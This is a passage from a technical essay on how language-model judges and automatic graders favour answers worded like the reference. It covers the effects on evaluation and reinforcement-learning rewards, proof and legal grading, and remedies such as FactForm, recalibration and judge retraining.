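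The average Brier difference shifts by the average of these terms. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones, so each mistake favoured whichever rule was less confident in the rejected answer. The total shift of 0.342 implies that the chosen rules were, on average, about 0.50 less confident than the models in those 48 answers.

This experiment tested string matching rather than a judge's preference. When the researchers pooled the answers from the first set of questions, every language-model judge they tested made the same choice as the human labels, though this did not always hold within a single dataset and model. The identity also applies to judges, but they usually make fewer errors. If a judge rejected 5% of the correct answers and the difference in confidence was again 0.50, the shift would be about 0.04, which could reverse a true difference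 of 0.017 but not one of 0.103.

### A judge as the source of reward

Developers also use graders to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a grader gives each one a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. A common method, group relative policy optimisation, compares the rewards for answers to the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

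Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model writes eight correct answers and the judge rejects one because of its wording. The average reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so each accepted answer has an advantage of 0.38 and the rejected one has an advantage of −2.65. If the judge had accepted all eight, every advantage would be zero and the question would have no effect on the model. On questions the model already answers reliably, the training signal therefore comes only from the judge's mistakes.

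If those mistakes fall mostly on rewordings, training should push the model towards the references' style. The model does not see the reference while answering, so at first it can learn only what many references have in common, such as short noun phrases or a particular way of writing units. After many passes through the same questions, it could also learn the wording of individual references. When the model answers from a source text and the judge favours that text's phrasing, the model can copy the phrasing from the start, so its style would probably shift fastest in that case. Training often includes a penalty for moving far from the original model, which would slow the shift.

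This drift is a prediction from how the training works, and nobody seems to have measured it with a language-model judge. The closest evidence on training comes from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which studied a rule-based verifier, a program that compares a model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the reference. The verifier recognises some equivalent formulas but still rejects many correct answers. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of the about 226,000 answers it marked wrong were correct. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and found one mistake. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and by differences in notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other.

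Xu and colleagues then trained two Qwen models with this verifier on 5,000 difficult questions. On average, the verifier wrongly rejected about 20% of the answers the models wrote during training. Early in training, it marked every answer wrong for 50% of the questions, compared with 35% under the language-model labels. A question whose answers all get zero teaches the model nothing, so the verifier's errors made many of the hardest questions useless for training. Adding a small language model to identify wrongly rejected answers sped up training and raised pass rates by up to 10%.

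The study shows that rejecting correct answers slows learning, but it did not measure whether the models' wording moved towards the references. The share of wrongly rejected answers stayed high throughout training, which does not suggest that the models quickly learned to write what the verifier accepts. The share of questions with at least one such rejection rose to about half, but that share is cumulative, so it cannot fall.

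*SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of ways to grade legal answers, gives a hint that prompts can become adapted to a judge. It reports that prompts tuned on a strict judge fitted that judge specifically, while prompts tuned on a lenient judge worked better with other judges. But a judge can be strict for many reasons besides wording, and tuning a prompt changes a model's behaviour less than training does.

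A developer can test a judge before using it as a reward. The benchmark *VerifyBench* (2025) tests reference-based reward systems on numbers, mathematical expressions, multiple-choice answers and text strings. The text strings are the most relevant to exact-match preference because they leave the most room for rewording.

### What copying from a source gains and costs

A reward for copying is not always harmful when a model answers from a source text, because readers can check a quotation more easily than a paraphrase. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, measured this trade-off with models of that time. They defined five kinds of answer:

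- extractive, which consists only of passages from the sources
- quoted, which joins exact quotations with a few linking words
- paraphrased, which conveys the same information as the cited quotations in other words
- entailed, which may also condense the quotations and leave things out
- abstractive, which may add claims without a citation

People rated seven systems' answers to web searches, medical questions, requests for simpler language and questions that needed several steps of reasoning. As answers became more abstractive, their perceived usefulness rose by up to 200%, but the share of properly cited sentences fell by up to 50%, and people took up to three times as long to check the citations. A reader checking an exact quotation only has to make sure that it keeps its original context, while checking a paraphrase also requires comparing its meaning with the source's.

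The answers behind these figures differed in much more than wording. The more abstractive ones were also shorter or contained extra information, which may be why people found them more useful. The citation methods differed too. A program found the sources of exact quotations by matching strings, whereas GPT-4 had to identify the support for rewritten sentences and could miss some.

Still, a judge that prefers copied text would push a model towards the extractive end of this range. That may suit a medical or legal search tool whose users check every claim, but it would make the answers worse for someone who asked for a simple explanation of a technical page.

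### When the reference also fixes a method

A long answer can differ from the reference in its reasoning as well as its wording. For example, a theorem may have more than one valid proof, and a grader that favors the reference's proof could mark down the others. Rewording the reference does not test for this, because a reworded proof keeps the same steps.

In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had experts mark 435 model-written proofs from 0 to 7. The experts used a marking scheme for each problem but were told to credit valid alternatives. Six models then marked the same proofs with different materials. The table shows how many points, on average, the models' marks were from the experts'.

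| Grader | Neither | Reference proof | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

A reference proof made every grader more accurate, and a marking scheme helped more. Adding the reference proof to the scheme improved the average only for o3. Part of the scheme's advantage came from the experts having used the same one. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a different scheme for the same problems, its marks moved further from the experts'.

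The results do not separate valid proofs that took another route from the rest, so the overall error does not show how the graders treated them. The researchers inspected 50 proofs on which their best grader was often off by at least two points. It tended to give too much credit to proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme, even when their central claims were false. This resembles giving too much credit to a wrong answer whose wording nearly matches the reference, except that here the similarity is in structure.

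A grader can depend less on a single route if it has several reference proofs. In *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025), a model groups the known proofs of a problem by similarity and marks each new proof against the closest group. The matched reference reduced the average error from 1.76 to 1.58 points on one set of proofs, but only from 2.32 to 2.27 on another. Adding a marking scheme derived from the reference reduced the errors further, to 1.26 and 1.49. The comparison included no grader with an unmatched reference, so it doesn't show how much the matching contributed.

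References do not help every grader. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on grading 48 proofs, with and without a reference proof and marking scheme. On average, the models agreed more with experts when they had these materials, but smaller models such as GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B did better without them. These smaller models often failed to follow the reference proof and invented details. Even with the materials, every model scored below 0.70 on a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises larger disagreements more, while two experts reached 0.76.

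Ospanov and colleagues made their proofs by inserting errors into the reference solutions. The set therefore tests whether a grader can find a flaw in a proof very close to the reference. It contains no valid proofs that use a different method, so good results on it would not show that a grader treats such proofs fairly.

The problem is worse in law, where two conflicting conclusions can both be acceptable. German examination law forbids examiners from marking a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong, though a weaker argument may still earn fewer points. Nagl notes that a single reference answer covers only one route to a solution. On BenGER, a benchmark of German case solutions, the judge's marks correlated at 0.76 with the average of three human reviewers. The marks differed most on presentation and on results reached by a different line of reasoning.

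Marking schemes can have the same fault. Suppose the first issue in a case is worth four points and determines whether a second issue, worth six, arises at all. A student who argues well that the second issue does not arise can earn only four of the ten points. Marking this answer out of four would instead give full credit for a much shorter answer. Nagl concludes that the examiner needs a separate rule for such answers, and that nobody has yet tested automatic graders of legal answers with deliberately written alternative solutions.

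On a small set of scripts from German law exams, GPT-5 agreed most closely with human markers when it had both the sample solution and the grading scheme, and the scheme helped more than the solution. The same additions made GPT-5.1 agree less with the markers. As with the proofs, average agreement doesn't show how the model grades a student whose reasoning differs from the sample solution.

A reference can also be too narrow for the question. In one case Buskila describes, the question was whether alprazolam, an anti-anxiety drug, can lower blood pressure. The reference stated that alprazolam works as well as captopril, a blood-pressure drug, in emergency patients with very high readings. Gemma 3 4B answered yes and received an average score of 0.83 out of 1. GPT-4.1-nano answered that doctors do not typically use or recommend alprazolam for high blood pressure, and received 0.04.

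The more cautious answer did not contradict the reference, which covers only one group of patients. A somewhat lower score may have been fair because it did not directly answer the question. Buskila chose the case because it had the largest difference of this kind in the dataset, and the difference is in content as well as wording. But under its prompt, the judge had to assess both clinical safety and factual correctness, and a score near zero is hard to justify on either ground.

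## Making a grader depend less on wording

A grader's owner can try to make it accept more correct rewordings with a change as small as a new sentence in the prompt or as large as retraining the judge. Most of these changes can also let more wrong answers pass. The studies below suggest changes worth trying, but none measured the wording gap before and after a change, so the owner needs to run the paired test to find out whether it worked.

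### Instructions

The easiest change is to tell the judge which differences in wording to ignore. A list of specific cases is safer than a general request to be lenient, which leaves the degree of leniency up to the judge. The prompt for FactForm, a grader presented in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, treats an answer as equivalent to the reference if it gives an alias, an abbreviation, another spelling, the same quantity in other units, or the same date at the precision the question requires. A careful reader would also have to accept the two as the same answer.

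Judges with such instructions still make strict errors. The same paper tested three ordinary judges whose prompts told them to accept equivalent wording, and they withheld 16% to 20% of the marks that correct answers deserved. Gaps in the references could account for all of these errors, so the errors don't prove that the judges ignored the instruction. The paper estimates that the dataset's own labels, which depend on agreement with the references, count about 22% of the factually correct answers as wrong.

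For long answers, a grader also needs an instruction about methods that differ from the reference's. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write proofs for olympiad problems and used another model to grade them. Their strict grading prompt describes the "Reference solution as an anchor for sufficiency, not exclusivity", so a proof can earn full marks whether or not it follows the reference's method. If a proof takes another valid route, the grader must match each step to the part of the marking scheme with the same logical role and award those points.

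The evidence for this rule is weak. Qu and colleagues compared five complete prompts on 438 proofs that people had marked. The strict prompt came closest to the human marks, with an average error of 1.21 points, compared with 1.36 to 1.57 for the others. But it also includes an instruction to penalise a proof automatically for omitting a step in the marking scheme, which works against the rule, and we can't tell from the comparison which of the two instructions helped. The researchers also subtracted each problem's average mark before calculating the errors, so taking two points off every proof would not have increased a grader's error.

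The rule refers to a reference solution, which the final grader isn't given. Qu and colleagues left it out because adding it to the marking scheme made grading slightly worse (an error of 1.26 instead of 1.19, measured against Gemini 3 Pro's marks).

A prompt that helps one judge may do little for another. *Judging the Judges* combined a rubric, reasoning before the verdict and a second run with the answers in reverse order. Agreement with people rose by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were smaller and not statistically significant, although a test with 400 comparisons could easily miss a gain of less than four or five points.

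Some prompt changes have opposite effects on different judges. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, had four open judges score texts in 27 languages with nine kinds of prompt. Translating the instructions from English into the language of the text raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 on a five-point scale but lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32 on the same texts. The choice of judge accounted for 8.7% of the variation in scores, the choice of prompt for 1.2%, and differences in how prompts affected each judge for another 5.6%.

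Neither study tested for exact-match preference. Most of the texts that Mehrabi and colleagues used were human-written references, and the judges had no other reference to compare them with. Still, the results are a good reason to test an instruction on the judge that will use it. The test should include wrong answers worded differently from the reference, because a judge told to accept looser paraphrases may accept those too.

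### The marking scale

Changing from graded marks to "correct" or "incorrect" takes no extra work and seems to make undeserved marks harder to get. Khatore and colleagues had models write evasive or padded answers to see whether judges would overrate them. On a set of difficult science questions, answers using one of these manipulations scored above the plain answers in 13% to 49% of cases under graded marking and in 0% to 9% under binary marking.

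Part of that difference follows from how the researchers defined success. On the graded scale, a rise from 0.3 to 0.4 counted as a success, whereas a binary mark can only rise from 0 to 1. Most manipulations lowered the average mark on both scales. None of them involved copying from the reference, so the results don't show which scale better reduces exact-match preference.

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* shows the trade-off more clearly, because its three ordinary judges were all the same model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with the same references. The binary judge gave wrong answers an average of 0.027 and took an average of 0.198 off correct ones. The judge with five possible marks gave wrong answers more, 0.071, but took less off correct ones, 0.161. The binary prompt also ruled out credit for partly correct answers, so the scale may not explain the whole difference.

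Binary marking is therefore a good fit when the main concern is undeserved credit. It may make grading worse when the goal is to credit correct rewordings, because a judge that is uncertain about a synonym can no longer give it most of the marks.

### Reasoning before the verdict

A judge that reasons before giving a mark can work out that 8.3 minutes is 498 seconds, or recall that a chemical has a second name. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had small Qwen 3 models pick the better of two responses, with reasoning switched on and off. For the 4-billion-parameter model, reasoning raised accuracy by 10.5 points and took 1.8 times as much computation. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt instead raised accuracy by only 4.5 points and took about eight times the computation.

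Reasoning also made this judge more consistent when the researchers added distractions, such as a claim that most people preferred one response. When they padded the worse response, the judge's consistency was 83% with reasoning and 74% without. The six kinds of distraction they tested did not include copied wording.

The benefit of reasoning was uneven. Even with reasoning, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on safety and difficult chat comparisons. For the two larger models, a detailed rubric worked better than reasoning on safety, where the right choice depends on following a policy. A grader's owner whose marking rules are just as specific may gain more from writing them into a rubric than from adding reasoning.

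Reasoning can also cause errors. In *Judging Against the Reference*, GPT-4o's reasoning sometimes led it to override the reference it was supposed to apply. Reasoning could similarly lead a judge to accept a loose paraphrase that changes the meaning, which would be a lenient error. Nobody seems to have measured how often that happens.

### Several phrasings of the reference

If the reference list contains both "nuclear weapon" and "atomic bomb", the grade no longer depends on whether the judge treats them as equivalent. The owner has to write and check the extra phrasings only once per question.

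Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, developed a version of this idea, called ParaEval, for multiple-choice tests. These tests often score a model by the probability it gives to the text of each option, and the most probable option counts as its answer. A model may then fail because the right option uses a phrase it finds unusual. ParaEval adds up to five paraphrases of each option and gives the option the score of its best phrasing:

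score of option i = max over phrasings j of log P(phrasing j of option i | question)

To test ParaEval, the researchers trained one model on English text and another on a Spanish translation of the same text. The two models should have learned the same facts, but their scores differed by more than two points under ordinary scoring. ParaEval reduced the gap to less than one point.

A tester who rewords the correct option should also reword the wrong ones. Suppose a model gives "nuclear weapon" a probability of 0.02 and the wrong option "chemical weapon" 0.03, so it gets the question wrong. If the tester adds "atomic bomb", at 0.05, the right option wins. But a paraphrase of the wrong option, such as "poison gas", might be at 0.06, in which case the model did prefer the wrong answer. Rewording only the correct option hides this and inflates the score. Janeiro and colleagues put the inflation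 at 5 to 8 points in their introduction and at about 8% to 14% in their detailed results for one family of science questions. Rewording only the wrong options lowered accuracy by about 12% to 13%.

A judge marks an existing answer, so it has no wrong options to reword. The nearest equivalent is for its owner to list common wrong answers in several phrasings. Each accepted phrasing on the judge's list also gives a wrong answer another chance to match. If the judge mistakenly matches a wrong answer to each phrasing 1% of the time, and these mistakes are independent, a list of five phrasings raises the rate to 4.9%. Mistakes on similar phrasings probably tend to coincide, which would keep the rate lower.

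Translation researchers have disagreed about the value of extra references. Freitag and colleagues disputed in 2020 that several references help in evaluating the best systems, according to Zouhar and Bojar's *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* (2024). Zouhar and Bojar found a modest benefit in English-to-Czech translation. The average rank correlation between six automatic metrics and human ratings rose from 0.154 with the best single set of references to 0.166 with four sets. Gains became negligible after about seven references.

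The most expensive references in that study, written by translation scholars, worked slightly worse than those from a good commercial agency (0.147 against 0.154). The scholars had restructured sentences to sound natural in Czech, which made it harder for the metrics to match the references with machine translations. Someone who can afford only one reference per question should probably ask for plain, conventional wording. Judges already accept many paraphrases that simple metrics mark down, so they may gain less from extra references than these metrics did.

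Adding phrasings to the list also affects the paired test. If the list now includes the rewording used in the test, that rewording matches it exactly, so the gap will shrink even if the judge is as literal as before. The retest needs rewordings that are not on the list.

### Facts in place of wording

When an answer doesn't match the reference, FactForm checks it against facts before deciding whether to reject it. First, a language model writes up to three Wikipedia searches for the question. A program collects about 4,000 characters of relevant passages, and the model condenses them into a short note or reports that they don't settle the question. The model doesn't see the answer at this stage, so the answer can't influence the evidence, and the same note can be used for every answer to that question.

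The judge then receives the question, the references, the note and the answer, and fills in a form. It records whether the answer commits to one claim and how that claim relates to the references. If the claim doesn't match, the judge records whether the note supports it. The judge's own knowledge comes into play only if the answer differs from every reference and the note doesn't settle the matter. A program converts these choices into a score:

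| What the judge records | Score |
|---|---|
| No real answer | 0 |
| Several candidate answers | 0.25 |
| Matches a reference, or is more specific and consistent with it | 1 |
| No match, but the note supports the answer | 1 |
| No match, and the note contradicts the answer | 0 |
| Less precise than the references, note silent | 0.85 |
| Only some of the items requested, note silent | 0.6 |
| Different from the references, note silent, judge believes it correct | 0.75 |
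| Same, but judge unsure | 0.5 |
| Same, but judge believes it incorrect | 0 |

If the answer also states something false about the very thing the question asks, the program multiplies this score by 0.25. The result, B, makes up most of the final score. The rest is h, the judge's own estimate of the probability that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer:

final score = 0.9 × B + 0.1 × h

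Suppose the reference is "nuclear weapon" and the answer is "atomic bomb", which the judge doesn't recognize as equivalent. If the note includes the fact that an atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima, B is 1, and with an h of 0.95 the answer scores 0.995. Without a useful note, the judge's own knowledge can bring B to 0.75 and the final score to 0.77. An answer that copied the reference would get a B of 1 in both cases, so wording can still affect the score when the note lacks the relevant information.

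The researchers tested FactForm on 998 new answers to trivia and search questions. People marked 400 of them for factual correctness without seeing the references, and judged 384 of those clearly correct or incorrect. In the table, the lenient error is the average score of wrong answers, the strict error is the average amount by which correct answers fall short of full marks, and the balanced error is the mean of the two.

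| Grader | Lenient error | Strict error | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 | 0.416 |
| Token F1 | 0.069 | 0.666 | 0.368 |
| Judge with five marks | 0.071 | 0.161 | 0.116 |
| Judge scoring from 0 to 1 | 0.062 | 0.169 | 0.116 |
| Binary judge | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 |

FactForm had half the strict error of the best ordinary judge on that measure. Its lenient error was about the same as that judge's but almost three times the binary judge's.

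The improvement came from answers labeled wrong based on the dataset's references. On these, FactForm's balanced error was 0.156, compared with 0.316 to 0.346 for the three judges. On answers labeled correct, the binary judge did better than FactForm (0.192 against 0.244). FactForm thus mainly compensates for incomplete references. The test doesn't show whether it treats copied and reworded answers more equally when the references are complete.

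Individual cases show FactForm's strengths and weaknesses. For the largest city in Ohio, the reference was still Cleveland, and FactForm correctly accepted "Columbus". For the number on the Beaufort wind scale that corresponds to a gale, the reference was 8, but FactForm accepted "9" because of a loosely worded note that gales span forces 8 and 9. In the third case, FactForm failed because of wording. The question was which team is nicknamed the "Black Caps", and the reference was "New Zealand national cricket team". FactForm gave "New Zealand Cricket" a score of 0.02, although the human markers accepted it.

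Both the note and the form helped. The strict error rose from 0.082 to 0.115 without the note, and to 0.114 with the note but no form, when the judge only estimated the probability that the answer was correct. An owner who doesn't want to adopt the form can add the note to an existing judge's prompt, which lowered the balanced errors of the three judges to between 0.095 and 0.097. For the binary judge, most of the benefit was in lenient errors, which fell below 0.01, while its strict error only fell from 0.198 to 0.184.

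FactForm may be less useful with a different judge. With GPT-6.1 Terra as the judge, its balanced error was 0.071 on the 285 answers that all the graders scored, compared with 0.050 to 0.051 for the ordinary judges. This difference could be due to chance. The 285 answers were the less disputed ones, because Terra had declined to mark many of the others under the ordinary prompts. FactForm also costs $0.0034 per answer, about four times the $0.0008 for an ordinary judge. It relies on Wikipedia, so it is limited to subjects that Wikipedia covers well.

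### Recalibration

An owner can also leave the judge alone and correct its scores afterwards. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a method, CaLLM, for judges that choose between two responses. A separate model learns from human choices where the judge's confidence is wrong and adjusts it. The error for a group of comparisons, such as those in which the first response is longer, is the largest value over all ranges of confidence of

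|average of (human choice − judge's confidence)|

where the human choice is 1 if the person preferred the first response and 0 otherwise. CaLLM tries to make this small for many groups at once. It can correct a group nobody has named, provided that the judge's errors there leave a pattern in the numerical description of the two responses. If the owner names the group, the method no longer has to infer who belongs to it.

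In tests on five sets of human preferences, CaLLM reduced the errors associated with response order by a median of 64%, with length by 60%, and with the judge's own model family by 46%. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points. Naming the groups reduced the remaining length errors by about a third.

The groups did not include lexical overlap with a reference, but a grader's owner could add it. The owner would first need to adapt the method to marks for single answers and to prompts that include a reference. The method also needs many human labels. On the smallest dataset, with 709 comparisons, naming the groups reduced the error for order only from 13.4% to 12.5%, which is within the margin of error.

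Recalibration can produce lenient errors even when it works as intended. Suppose a judge gives each of 100 reworded answers a confidence of 0.45, and people accept 70 of them. Recalibration then raises the confidence for all 100 to 0.70. If answers pass at 0.5, this removes 70 strict errors and creates 30 lenient ones. The method can avoid this only if some other feature distinguishes the right rewordings from the wrong ones.

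### Training the judge

Retraining is the most expensive option, and it requires being able to change the judge's weights. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) started from pairs of responses in which people had preferred one. GPT-4o wrote additional bad responses with an appealing but irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone or invented citations. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the judge for choosing the good response.

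The researchers measured how often a correct verdict became wrong when they added such a feature. For Qwen 2.5 7B, training with the special examples lowered the rate from 26.9% to 10.8%, while the same training without them lowered it only to 20.7%. On four general tests of judging, the judge trained with the special examples did better than the untrained model but slightly worse than the one trained without them. The study covered 12 biases, but not a preference for the reference's wording.

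After training, the judge was right on 77.4% of comparisons with an added feature but only 72.1% of the originals. The features always worked against the better response, so the judge may have learned to treat them as signs of a bad one. Training only on wrong near-copies and correct rewordings could similarly teach a judge to distrust copied answers. The training set should therefore also include correct copies and wrong answers in fresh words, so that wording doesn't predict the right verdict.

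### Accepting the changed grader

Before adopting a changed grader, the owner should rerun the paired test on questions that weren't used to develop it. The old and new graders should mark the same set of answers, including wrong answers in both wordings.

The owner has to set separate limits for strict and lenient errors, because an average can hide a bad trade. FactForm's strict error was 0.116 lower than the binary judge's, and its lenient error was 0.046 higher. If a share θ of the answers is correct, FactForm makes less error in total when

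θ × 0.116 > (1 − θ) × 0.046

which means when more than about 28% of the answers are correct. For a model that is still failing most of its questions, as often happens early in training, the binary judge would be the better choice.

The grader's owner should fix the limits before the run and apply them to the unfavourable end of the confidence interval, as in the FactForm test. Suppose the owner will tolerate a grader that accepts at most 2% of wrong answers. If it accepts none of 150, the upper end of the interval (one-sided, 95%) is about 2%, and the grader just passes. If it accepts three, the test needs about 390 wrong answers for the upper end to be that low. The limit should hold separately for near-copies and for wrong answers in fresh words, since a change to the grader can improve results on one group and worsen them on the other.

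The owner also needs to check the grader on real answers, and human marking is most useful on the disputed ones. In the FactForm test, people marked all 167 answers on which FactForm disagreed with at least one of the three judges, plus 233 drawn at random from the other 831. Each random answer then counted as about 3.6 answers. Without this weighting, FactForm's balanced error would have appeared to be 0.146 instead of 0.077, because the disputed answers were harder. People also found the disputed answers harder, as Cohen's kappa between the two annotators was 0.50, compared with 0.85 on the random ones. A third person should therefore settle any answers on which the first two disagree.

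The same arrangement works once the grader is in use. The owner can temporarily run the old and new graders side by side and send a person every answer that only one of them passes. The person should look up the facts without seeing the reference, and can then add any missing correct answers to the reference list. The owner should also send people a small random sample of the answers on which the graders agree, because two graders built on the same model may reject the same good rewording.
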